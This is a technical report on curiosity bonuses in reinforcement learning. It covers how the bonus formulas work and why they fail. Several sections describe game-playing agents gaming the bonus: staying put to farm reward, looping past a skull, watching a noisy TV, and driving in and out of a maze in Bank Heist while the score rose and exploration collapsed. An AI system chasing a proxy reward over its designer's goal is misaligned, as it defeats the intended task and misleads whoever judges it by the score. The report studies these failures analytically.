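# How curiosity bonuses go wrong when combined with a task reward

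## What a curiosity bonus is and why designers add one

A curiosity bonus is an extra reward that a learning agent computes for itself when it meets something new, surprising or informative. Designers add it to the task reward because an agent that learns from the task reward alone may never find the behaviour that earns it. The idea dates from around 1990, and its best-known successes are in video games. The bonus also goes wrong, often in ways a designer could have predicted from how the learning algorithm uses it.

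Curiosity bonuses are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, which in a video game is roughly what is on the screen. It then takes an action, such as pushing the joystick, and receives a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each situation. Training changes the policy so that actions followed by good results become more likely. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) traces this idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's "Law of Effect" of 1911. Games are usually played in episodes. The agent starts from an initial state, plays until the game ends, and starts over.

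The agent's objective is to maximise its return, the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the next reward matters. As γ approaches 1, later rewards count for more (Yuan 2022, *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*). With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 now. An agent can therefore learn to give up a smaller reward now for a larger one later, but only once it has discovered the later reward.

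An agent must therefore choose between exploring and exploiting. Yuan illustrates this with a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. A gambler who spreads coins evenly estimates the odds well but puts most of the money into bad machines. One who settles early on whichever machine has paid best so far may miss a better one. A common compromise, the ε-greedy rule, takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random action with some small probability ε. This rule is crude but sufficient for many tasks. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes reinforcement learning methods as highly effective when the reward is dense, meaning that it arrives often.

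### Sparse reward

A task reward is sparse when random behaviour almost never earns it. The standard example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari 2600 game in which the player steers a figure through rooms full of traps, with 24 rooms in the first level. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the steps needed to score the first points: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump onto a raised platform, climb down a second ladder, walk left and jump over an enemy skull, climb another ladder, and take a golden key. Walking off a platform or touching the skull is fatal, and the player scores no points before taking the key.

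Random search time grows exponentially with the number of stages in the route to a reward. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) expresses the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of completing each of five stages. If a random player completed each stage one time in ten, it would complete all five one time in 100,000, and a sixth stage would make that one in a million. In the real game, random play earns a reward about once every half a million steps.

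*Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that a standard algorithm called A3C consistently scored 0 on the game after 72 hours and more than 200 million frames of training. A purely random player, reaching the key about once in half a million steps, would have reached it many times in that span. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) gives similar odds for random play, and warns that an agent stuck in the first room has not necessarily failed at exploring. One reward in several hundred thousand steps is very little to learn from. Training also keeps moving the policy away from random play, and in the 2017 run the agent ended up choosing actions that killed the figure almost at once.

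Designers can also get around the problem without a curiosity bonus. The 2017 team tried rewarding the agent for reaching hand-picked spots in the first room, and it then got out of the room consistently, with a mean score of 400. In the 2018 work on demonstrations, each episode started from a carefully selected point in a recorded playthrough, so the agent had little left to search for. Both methods need somebody who already knows how to solve the room. The agent computes a curiosity bonus from its own experience, so the designer can use the same formula in a game that nobody on the team has finished.

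### The summed reward

The usual recipe replaces the reward with a sum:

r = task reward + λ × curiosity bonus

The task reward, also called the extrinsic reward, is given for doing what the designer wants. The curiosity bonus, or intrinsic reward, is given for things like reaching unfamiliar states or making observations that the agent predicted badly. The bonus gives the agent something to learn from while the task reward is zero. The bonus weight λ (β in some papers) sets how much the bonus counts relative to the task reward.

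The designer intends the bonus to draw the agent from room to room until it finds the task reward, then shrink as the rooms become familiar, leaving the task reward to guide the agent. But the learning algorithm receives only the single number r and adjusts the policy to raise the discounted sum of r, so a point from the bonus counts exactly as much as a point from the task. Barto bases the whole approach on this point, writing that the processes that learn from reward treat intrinsic and extrinsic reward alike. He also clarifies that the "agent" of the theory is only the component that learns from reward, so whatever computes the bonus is part of that component's environment, even when both run inside the same robot.

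With γ = 0.99 again, a goal worth 1 point that is 100 steps away along a familiar route has a discounted value of about 0.37. If the agent can instead stay where it is and collect a weighted bonus of 0.01 on every step, and this bonus never fades, staying forever is worth 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. The best policy under the summed reward is therefore to stay put, and a better learning algorithm will only find that policy sooner. Every failure of curiosity bonuses discussed below starts this way: the designer intends the bonus as a means to the task reward, but adding it to the task reward makes it an end in itself.

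A bonus that fades removes this problem, but Yuan points out that once the bonus has decayed to zero, the agent has no further incentive to explore, even if it hasn't found what it needed.

### Where the idea came from

In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull's drive theory traced all behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, either directly or through learned associations. Barto collects observations that did not fit this theory. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat. Rats cross electrified grids to reach new places, and monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without any reward, and his 1950 study of them is apparently where the term "intrinsic motivation" first appeared. Daniel Berlyne later suggested that moderate amounts of novelty,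 surprise and complexity attract a curious animal.

In an influential 1959 paper, Robert White grouped such urges together as a need to deal effectively with the environment. He placed them in "the spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis", when needs such as hunger are not pressing. The plain sum above has no such ordering and adds the bonus at the same rate whatever else is going on.

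The best-known early curiosity bonus in software is Jürgen Schmidhuber's, from *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). (Barto also mentions Douglas Lenat's AM, a 1976 program that searched for "interesting" things, and Richard Sutton's "exploration bonus" of 1991.) Schmidhuber's design had a world model, which predicted the next input, and a controller, which chose the actions. The controller received a reward whenever the model's prediction was wrong. As the model learned, its errors in that part of the world fell, the reward shrank and the controller moved on, which Schmidhuber called boredom. He also saw "no need for devising a separate system" because the mechanism that learned ordinary goals could learn curiosity as well. Using one mechanism for both is elegant, but it also causes the problems this report describes.

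Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, warned that a controller rewarded for its model's prediction errors will focus on the inherently unpredictable parts of a partly random world, because the model keeps making errors there without improving. He proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead, and the paper's algorithm already adds this curiosity reward to the external reward. In a partly random artificial world of 100 states, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than under random search.

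That experiment measured how well the agent learned about its world, not how well it performed a task. *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (Schmidhuber, 2005) reports that curiosity rewards sped up the collection of external reward in other experiments. The paper assumes that building a world model is good, and explicitly sets aside the worry that "curiosity may kill the cat".

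### Fifteen rooms instead of two

The most famous demonstration came about 25 years later, from Google DeepMind. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) gave an Atari agent a novelty bonus that was larger the less often the agent had seen a screen like the current one. Exact counts are useless here because the same screen rarely appears twice, so the team estimated a "pseudo-count" from a statistical model of the images. They trained agents with and without the bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge* and tracked the agents' positions by reading the console's memory, which the agents could not access.

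After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had seen 15 of the 24 rooms, while the agent without it had seen two. The agent with the bonus had an average score of 2,461 by then and 3,439 after 100 million frames. Most agents published at the time averaged close to zero. In the 2017 work on feature space, an agent with a different novelty bonus reached 14 rooms, so the result did not depend on one formula.

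These results also depended on a change to the learning rule. Bellemare and colleagues mixed in the return that the agent actually obtained in each episode, which helps when rewards come late. Without that change, the agent with the bonus still explored much more than the agent without it, but its performance soon collapsed. The bonus helps an agent find a reward, but learning to get back to it is a separate problem.

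The paper's wider test is quoted less often, and its results are more mixed. The team added the bonus to A3C and ran it on 60 Atari games. Counting a game as learned if the score was at least 50% better than random play, plain A3C failed in 15 games and the version with the bonus failed in 10, a real gain on the hard games. But in the table of final scores for games with some randomness in the controls, plain A3C scored best in 26 games and the version with the bonus in 24. In *H.E.R.O.* the score was about 15,100 with the bonus and 32,600 without it, and in *Up and Down* it was about 8,700 with the bonus and 34,400 without it. The paper does not trace the cause of these drops, and some of the gap may be luck between runs, but they are still a reason not to add a bonus by default.

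Wayfarer, the agent in Lintunen and Machado's *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), set the state of the art on ten of the hardest Atari games for agents that learn from a single stream of experience. Some of its largest gains were in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Wayfarer still generates rewards for itself, but it uses them only to train a set of reusable skills. The network that decides when to use a skill learns from the task reward.

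### What goes wrong

Five failures recur when designers add a curiosity bonus to a task reward. The first, which Schmidhuber foresaw, is attraction to noise, or the noisy-TV problem, in which a source of randomness holds the agent's attention although the agent can learn nothing from it. The second is bonus exploitation, in which the agent collects the bonus through behaviour that brings no useful exploration. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* describes an agent that jumped back and forth over a moving skull, which may be an example. The third is distraction, in which the agent pursues the bonus and loses task reward that was already within reach. The fourth is sensitivity to the bonus weight, which Bellemare and colleagues chose by trying a coarse range of values and keeping the best. Finally, the bonus can bias the final policy. Yuan notes that intrinsic rewards may change which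 policy is optimal, so an agent that maximizes the combined reward can still do the task worse than it could.

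## What novelty, prediction-error and information-gain bonuses measure

Novelty bonuses depend on how often the agent has visited a state, prediction-error bonuses on how badly it predicted what came next, and information-gain bonuses on how much its beliefs changed. In a small, predictable world, all three fade as the agent explores, so the choice between them hardly matters. They behave differently from one another when the world is large or random, or when it changes with every episode.

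The formulas are easy to check in a toy world with no randomness. The world is a corridor of five rooms in a row, and in each episode the agent walks from room 1 to room 5 in four moves.

### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus needs only a tally for each state:

b(s) = 1/√N(s)

Here b(s) is the bonus for entering state s, and N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited s, including the current visit. For each room in the corridor, the agent earns a bonus of 1 on the first visit, 0.71 on the second, 0.50 on the fourth and 0.10 on the hundredth.

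The bonus uses a square root because the error in an average of n noisy measurements shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so the bonus tracks how unsure the agent should still be about a state. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, studied an algorithm of this kind that keeps a count for each state-action pair. The bonus makes it possible to prove a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best policy.

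Some papers use 1/N instead, which gives 0.01 on the hundredth visit. The choice matters. Bellemare and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng that a bonus smaller than a constant times 1/N cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent explores too little.

### Pseudo-counts from a density model

The pseudo-counts behind the 15-room result in *Montezuma's Revenge* come from a density model, which gives every possible screen a probability based on the screens so far. When a screen s arrives, the agent looks up its probability ρ(s), trains the model on s once, and looks up the new probability ρ′(s). If the model were simply counting, the two values would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of screens. Solving those two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

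N̂(s) = ρ(s)(1 − ρ′(s)) / (ρ′(s) − ρ(s))

Suppose a model assigns a screen probability 0.02. If training on the screen once more raises this to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 2. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, since a model that barely changes must already have been trained on many similar screens. The Atari bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new screen and about 0.004 in the second case. The 0.01 prevents division by zero.

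Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, where the chicken spent far more time. But both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts (about 1,285 for the far side and 140,000 for the start), and the ratio between them was also wrong. The pseudo-count ranks screens by familiarity reasonably well, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the number of visits.

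### Random network distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* objects that pseudo-counts are hard to scale to many copies of a game running in parallel. Its own bonus, RND, uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and turns each screen x into a list of numbers. The predictor network f̂ learns to reproduce that list. The bonus is the squared distance between the two lists:

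b(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

At each step the agent runs the new screen through both networks and takes the squared distance between their outputs as its bonus. It later trains the predictor to match the target on the screens it has collected. Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs like those they have trained on, so the predictor's error is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks with repetition, even though the target's output means nothing in itself.

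If the predictor learned to copy the target on every possible input, the bonus would disappear everywhere, including in places the agent has never seen. The team tested for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of a second digit, and measured its error on new images of that second digit. The error was higher when the predictor had trained on fewer examples, so ordinary training did not produce a perfect copy.

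RND takes little compute, but its inputs need to be scaled properly. The target network's weights are frozen, so it can't adapt to the scale of its inputs, and badly scaled screens can all produce nearly the same output. The team therefore subtracted each pixel's running mean and divided by its running standard deviation.

### Bonuses that reset each episode

The bonuses described so far measure novelty over the whole of training. Many test environments now generate a new map for every episode, so an agent that visits the top-left corner of one map learns little about the top-left corner of the next. An episodic bonus resets at the start of each episode.

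Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *NovelD*, combined a lifetime measure with an episodic one:

b = max(novelty(s′) − α · novelty(s), 0) if this is the first visit to s′ in the episode, and 0 otherwise

Here s is the state the agent leaves, s′ is the state it enters, novelty is the RND error, and α is a scaling factor, for which 0.5 worked best. The agent earns the bonus for moving from a familiar state to an unfamiliar one. *BeBold* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the method, uses 1/N as the novelty measure and α = 1. Suppose that, in the corridor, the agent has walked as far as room 3 three times and never further. On its fourth walk, moving from room 2 to room 3 earns 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, and moving on into room 4 earns 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Without the first-visit rule, the agent could go back and forth between rooms 3 and 4 and earn a bonus each time it re-entered room 4.

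NovelD is meant to make coverage more even. In a test world with four corridors, of lengths 40, 10, 30 and 10, an agent with a plain count bonus averaged 66,000 visits to the longest corridor and 8,000 to one of the short ones. With count-based NovelD, every corridor received between 25,000 and 29,000 visits. RND gave the least even coverage, with almost all visits in the two short corridors, although its results varied a lot between runs.

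Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, found that NovelD depends heavily on the first-visit rule. When they removed the episodic count from NovelD and two similar methods, all three failed to learn a maze task they had solved with it. They also found that standard NovelD failed completely in MiniHack, a set of small tasks based on the dungeon game *NetHack*. The observation in MiniHack includes a clock, so no observation ever repeats and every step counts as a first visit.

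Their replacement, E3B, measures how different a state is from the others in the same episode:

b(sₜ) = φ(sₜ)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(sₜ), where C = Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + cI

E3B uses a neural network to turn each state s into a list of features φ(s), typically 256 to 1,024 numbers. The matrix C is the sum of φφᵀ over all earlier states in the episode, plus cI, where I is the identity matrix and c is a small constant that keeps C invertible. The bonus is large when the new features point in a direction that earlier states in the episode have hardly covered. If every room had its own feature, C would count the visits to each room and the bonus would be 1/(earlier visits + c), so E3B is an episodic count that also works when states are similar but not identical. After each step the agent updates the inverse of C, which takes computation that grows with the square of the number of features.

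A purely episodic bonus does not shrink over training. With fixed features, an agent that walks down the same corridor in every episode earns the same E3B bonus in the thousandth episode as in the first. *Rewarding Episodic Visitation Discrepancy for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same property in Never Give Up, a 2020 method that erases its episodic memory at the start of each episode. The persistent bonus keeps the agent exploring, but a designer who expects the task reward to dominate eventually will have to reduce the bonus by hand.

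Whether to reset the count each episode depends on how much the episodes have in common. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, trained agents to cross rooms with lava walls, giving each agent a bonus for reaching new map positions. Agents with a lifetime count earned an average task reward of 0.99 on a single map, 0.59 with three maps, 0.02 with ten, and 0.00 with a new map every episode. Agents with an episodic bonus earned between 0.78 and 0.98 in all these settings. On a fixed map with several dead ends, however, the lifetime count led to a reward of 0.96 and the episodic bonus to only 0.10. An agent whose count resets gets the same bonus for walking down the same dead end again as for trying another one.

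The choice of what to count can matter more than when the count resets. The same study then counted the game's text messages instead of the agents' positions. Agents with the lifetime bonus now earned 0.99 in the lava rooms even when no map repeated, presumably because messages mean the same thing on every map.

### Prediction error and the forward model

A prediction-error bonus, such as Schmidhuber's early one, needs a world model, which later papers call a forward model. It predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action. In its simplest form the bonus is the squared error:

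b = ‖f(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖²

Here sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ is the action, f(sₜ, aₜ) is the prediction and sₜ₊₁ is the state that followed. After each move, the agent receives the error as its bonus and trains the model on the outcome. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) starts from surprisal, −log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), which is larger when the model assigned the outcome a lower probability. If the model's predictions are bell curves of fixed width, surprisal reduces to the squared error, apart from constants.

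In the corridor example, five numbers represent each room, with a 1 in the room's own place and 0 elsewhere. The model first predicts all zeros, then shifts its prediction halfway towards what happened after each move. Each walk therefore halves its error and reduces the squared error to a quarter of its previous value.

| Walk | Count bonus for each room entered | Squared prediction error for each move |
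|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.000004 |

The count bonus falls on a fixed schedule, while the prediction error falls as fast as the model learns. A model that generalizes better might learn after two rooms that each door leads to the next number. Its error would then be close to zero even for rooms the agent had never entered, where the count bonus would still be at its highest.

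### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

In practice, agents usually see images, and a bonus for errors in predicting pixels attracts them to noise, as Schmidhuber foresaw. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict their movement in detail, and it has no effect on the agent.

Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) predicts features of the next image instead. An encoder network turns each image into a list of 288 numbers, φ(s). An inverse model then looks at two consecutive lists, φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁), and guesses which action the agent took in between. Training on those guesses shapes the encoder as well, so φ keeps whatever helps to identify the action. Moving leaves don't help, and the encoder has no incentive to represent them. A forward model predicts the next features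 from the current features and the action, and its error gives the bonus:

b = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ̂(sₜ₊₁) is the predicted list and η is a scaling factor.

The filter can remove too much. Pathak and colleagues wanted features that cover both what the agent controls and what it can't control but might be affected by, such as a car driven by someone else. The inverse model only has to identify the agent's own action, so nothing in its training ensures that φ represents the car. Burda and colleagues point out this risk and note that the features keep changing while the encoder trains, which makes the bonus less stable. In their tests without task reward, raw pixels did badly everywhere, but the features of an untrained random network did nearly as well as inverse-model features, which did better in only 55% of the Atari games. Training an inverse model may therefore add little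 in visually simple games.

### Four sources of prediction error

The RND paper lists four reasons why a prediction can be wrong, and a change to the corridor shows all of them.

The model may have seen too little data. This causes the error in the first rows of the table above, which shrinks as the agent revisits the same states.

The outcome may be random. Suppose the door out of room 4 now leads to room 5 or to a side room with equal probability. The best possible prediction gives each room a probability of 0.5, and its squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 every time the agent goes through the door.

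The model may be too weak or lack information it needs. If the door alternated between the two rooms from one walk to the next, nothing would be random, but a model with no record of earlier walks could still do no better than 0.5.

Finally, training may fail to find the best prediction the model can make. With the random door, the halfway rule never settles on 0.5, because each outcome pulls the prediction towards itself. The average squared error is about 0.67, of which 0.17 comes from the training rule.

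Only the error from too little data tells the agent that another visit will help. It is the reducible uncertainty that a bonus should measure. A better model or a better training method might remove the third and fourth kinds, but more exploration won't, and nothing removes the second. All four produce the same number, though, and the learning algorithm can't tell them apart. (Learning-progress bonuses, which measure the fall in the error instead, try to separate them.)

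RND avoids two of the four causes of prediction error by design. The target's output depends only on the current screen, so it is never random, and the designer can give the predictor the same structure as the target so that it can match the target's output. Imperfect training remains a problem, as does an endless supply of screens that look new, because the predictor never has enough data on them.

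### Information gain

Information gain measures learning directly. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models of its world, updates the distribution after each observation, and takes the size of the change as its bonus:

b = KL(new ‖ old) = Σ p_new(θ) log₂ [p_new(θ) / p_old(θ)]

Each θ is one possible model of the world, and p_old(θ) and p_new(θ) are its probabilities before and after the observation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the beliefs haven't changed and grows as the new beliefs differ more from the old ones. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits.

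In the earlier example of the door out of room 4, the agent might start with two models, each with probability 1/2. In the first, the door always leads to room 5. In the second, it leads to room 5 or the side room with equal probability. If the agent arrives in room 5, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first model to 2/3, an information gain of about 0.08 bits. If it arrives in the side room, the first model is ruled out and the gain is 1 bit. After that the bonus is zero, because the agent already knows the odds and can't learn more from the door, even though the outcome is still random.

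Exact updating is feasible for two models but not for every possible setting of a neural network's weights. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen et al., 2016) approximates it with a Bayesian neural network, which stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight instead of a single value. After each move, it estimates how far the new observation would shift those means and standard deviations, and computes the KL divergence between the shifted and original distributions. It then divides the result by a typical (median) divergence from recent episodes and adds it to the task reward.

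Dividing by the recent median can keep the bonus from fading. If all the information gains and their recent median fall by half, the bonus stays the same size. Houthooft and colleagues reply that the differences between gains disappear once the model has learned everything, so the bonus no longer favours one state over another. But a steady bonus at every step still rewards the agent for making an episode last longer.

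*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that the unscaled information gain tends to zero as data accumulates, given fairly mild conditions on the agent's starting beliefs. Prediction error has no such guarantee in a random environment. The proof concerns the limit of unlimited data and assumes the agent updates its beliefs correctly, so it doesn't establish how a rough approximation behaves in a training run of ordinary length.

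Information gain resists noise, but a bonus based on it may shrink too quickly to produce enough exploration. Bellemare and colleagues proved that the information gain from a mixture of density models is at most 1/N̂, where N̂ is the mixture's pseudo-count. With a small set of states, where pseudo-counts match real counts, this bound puts information gain below the limit in Kolter and Ng's proof. Bellemare and colleagues conclude that a bonus proportional to immediate information gain explores too little to guarantee near-optimal behaviour, and they recommend a bonus proportional to 1/√N̂ instead.

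### Disagreement among an ensemble

Information gain has another practical drawback, which is that the agent can compute it only after seeing the next state. Caron and colleagues therefore use its expected value, which the agent can estimate before it acts:

expected gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, the uncertainty of a prediction in bits, and the averages run over the models that the agent still considers possible. If every model gives the random door 50:50 odds, both terms are 1 bit and the expected gain is zero. If half the models predict room 5 with certainty and half predict the side room with certainty, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, each model's prediction has zero entropy, and the expected gain is 1 bit. The formula therefore measures disagreement between models, and a few separately trained networks can approximate the full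 set of possible models.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used a simpler measure, the variance of the predictions:

b = (1/K) Σₖ ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

K is the number of forward models (five in the experiments), fₖ is the prediction of model k, and f̄ is the average prediction. Each model starts from different random weights and trains on its own random sample of the agent's experience. In places the agent has visited often, the models' predictions converge and the bonus shrinks. With enough data, this also happens at the random door, because all five models learn to predict 50:50 odds. But five networks of the same design can also agree on a wrong prediction, which makes the bonus low in a place the agent doesn't understand.

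The computation an ensemble needs depends on the size and number of its models. In the comparisons reported by *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), ICM's forward model had 2.65 million parameters and its inverse model 2.21 million, while the ensemble had 26.47 million. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) reports that the ensemble method MAX beat the paper's own method with 16 or more models but fell well behind with fewer. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) found that an ensemble adds little computation if each member is a small network that predicts compressed features one step ahead.

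### Comparing the bonuses

| Bonus | What it rewards | Computing cost | Does it fade? | Failure to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | States the agent has rarely visited | Very low: one tally per state | Yes, as 1/√N | No use when states never repeat |
| Pseudo-count | Screens unlike earlier ones | Moderate: a density-model update for every screen | Yes, if the density model generalises well | Irrelevant changes that make old places look new |
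| RND | Screens unlike earlier ones | Low: two networks, one of them never trained | Nearly, as the predictor learns | A supply of new-looking screens; long stays in one region |
| NovelD | Crossing from familiar to unfamiliar states, once per episode | Low: RND plus a list of states visited | Yes, along with the RND error | Breaks when every observation is unique |
| E3B | Variety within one episode | Moderate: a matrix update at every step | No, it restarts each episode | Repeats the same dead end; competes with the task reward indefinitely |
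| Forward-model error | Outcomes the model predicted badly | Low to moderate: one network | Only if the world is predictable and the model good enough | Attraction to noise |
| ICM | Badly predicted outcomes, in features linked to the agent's actions | Moderate: an encoder, an inverse model and a forward model | Usually, if the noise is outside the agent's control | Noise that the agent's own actions trigger; missed events that it can't control |
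| Information gain | Observations that change the agent's beliefs | High: a belief update at every step | Yes, unless rescaling keeps it up | Exploration that stops too early; poor approximation of beliefs |
| Ensemble disagreement | Actions whose outcome the models dispute | Moderate to high: several networks | Yes, with enough data | Models that agree on a wrong answer |

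## Testing the bonus against noise: the noisy-TV problem

A prediction-error bonus never disappears in a random world, however well the agent learns. Suppose an outcome x has true probability p(x), and the agent's model gives it probability q(x). The average surprise, −ln q(x), splits into two parts:

average surprise = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The KL term measures how far the model q is from the true distribution p, and it shrinks to zero as data accumulate. The entropy H(p) is the randomness of the outcome, which no amount of data removes. A perfect model has q = p, so its average surprise is H(p). Burda and colleagues point out that an agent with a perfect model would therefore still seek out the most random transitions.

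The standard illustration is a television showing static, which gives the noisy-TV problem its name.

### A TV with 50 images

Suppose a TV shows one of 50 images at each step, all equally likely. A perfect model gives each image a probability of 1/50, so the surprise is ln 50, or about 3.91 nats, at every step, however many images have come before. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

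A count bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has seen an image, fades. After 5,000 steps the agent has seen each of the 50 images about 100 times, and the bonus is down to 0.1. Information gain falls faster. If the agent starts with no idea how often each image appears, the expected gain from the next image after N total views is roughly (50 − 1)/(2N) nats. The numerator is 49 because the frequencies sum to 1, so the last one follows from the other 49.

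| Views of each image so far | Surprise (perfect model) | Count bonus, 1/√n | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First view | 3.91 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 3.91 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 3.91 | 0.03 | 0.0005 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, watching this TV forever is worth 3.91/0.01 = 391 in surprise, while the earlier goal of 1 point, 100 steps away, is worth 0.37. Even with a bonus weight of 0.001, the TV is worth slightly more than the goal, at 0.39. With the same weight and a count bonus that has fallen to 0.1, the TV is worth at most 0.01.

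If the TV shows a new image every time, as real static does, every image has a count of 1, so the count bonus stays at 1 instead of fading. Information gain may not fade either, depending on the agent's model. An agent that keeps a separate tally for every possible image keeps learning about 0.4 nats from each new one, but an agent that models the pixels as independent coin tosses soon has almost nothing left to learn. A bonus that passes the test with 50 images can therefore fail it with fresh static.

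### The 2018 maze experiment

Burda and colleagues saw no such trap in their experiments on games, so they built one in a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It started in the room furthest from the goal and received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Without a bonus, the agent never found the goal. With a prediction-error bonus added to the task reward, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

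The team then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the TV to a random channel. They tested two versions of the bonus, one that predicted the features of an untrained random network and one that used inverse-dynamics features like those of the ICM. The TV drastically slowed learning in both cases, but after a long enough run, some agents learned to reach the goal consistently.

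It's hard to say how common these recoveries were, because the paper presents learning curves averaged over runs (three by default) and says only that agents recovered "sometimes". It also doesn't explain the recoveries. One plausible explanation is that an agent whose policy is still somewhat random occasionally reaches the goal by chance, and each time it does, the task reward reinforces the route it took.

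The maze experiment showed a long delay, from which some agents escaped. Such a delay is still a serious problem if it is longer than the designer's training budget, but later accounts often make the result sound more absolute. In *Curiosity-Critic*, a blog post about one of the newer remedies, Bhaskara credits Burda's team with showing that such an agent will stare at white noise forever.

### Who operates the TV

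*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes a TV that is already on from one that the agent switches on. Inverse-dynamics features protect the agent only from the first kind.

The ICM's encoder keeps information that helps identify the agent's action, so it need not represent a TV that flickers whatever the agent does. But if the agent changes the channel itself, as in the 2018 maze, a new picture is the best evidence that it pressed the button, and the encoder has to keep enough of the picture to detect the change. The forward model must then predict features of a random picture, and the agent receives the prediction error as a bonus.

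Hou and colleagues measured the effect in MountainCar, a simple task in which a car in a valley has to build up speed to climb out. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control, and whenever it set this above zero, the car froze and the agent saw random numbers instead of its position and speed. The team divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. With inverse-dynamics features, agents covered 91% of the bins in the ordinary version and 13% in the noisy one.

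A game can contain a noisy-TV trap without a designer adding one. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, found one in the unmodified Atari game *Bank Heist*. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. Each time the car leaves a maze and comes back, the banks reappear in random places. An agent trained only on the ICM bonus kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict the explosions or the banks' new positions.

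The trapped agent's score went up because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the share of the maze the agent covered dropped sharply over the same period. A designer looking only at the score would have concluded that exploration was going well.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

The oldest remedy is Schmidhuber's proposal of 1991 to reward improvement in the predictions. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write its one-step version as

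b = e(before) − e(after)

Here e(before) is the model's error on the latest transition, and e(after) is its error on the same transition after one training step. The idea is that training won't improve the model's predictions of static, so static should earn no bonus.

The formula doesn't quite achieve this, because it tests the model on the same outcome it has just trained on. Take the random door from the previous section, with a model that moves its prediction halfway towards each outcome. Each update cuts the model's average squared error to a quarter, from about 0.67 to about 0.17. The agent therefore earns 0.5 for "progress" on every pass through the door, forever, while the model gets no better at predicting the next pass. Smaller training steps reduce this false progress but don't remove it.

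**Learning Progress Monitoring.** The method of Hou and colleagues, LPM, avoids the problem with a second network. The first network predicts the next observation. The second, called the error model, predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is the difference:

b = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

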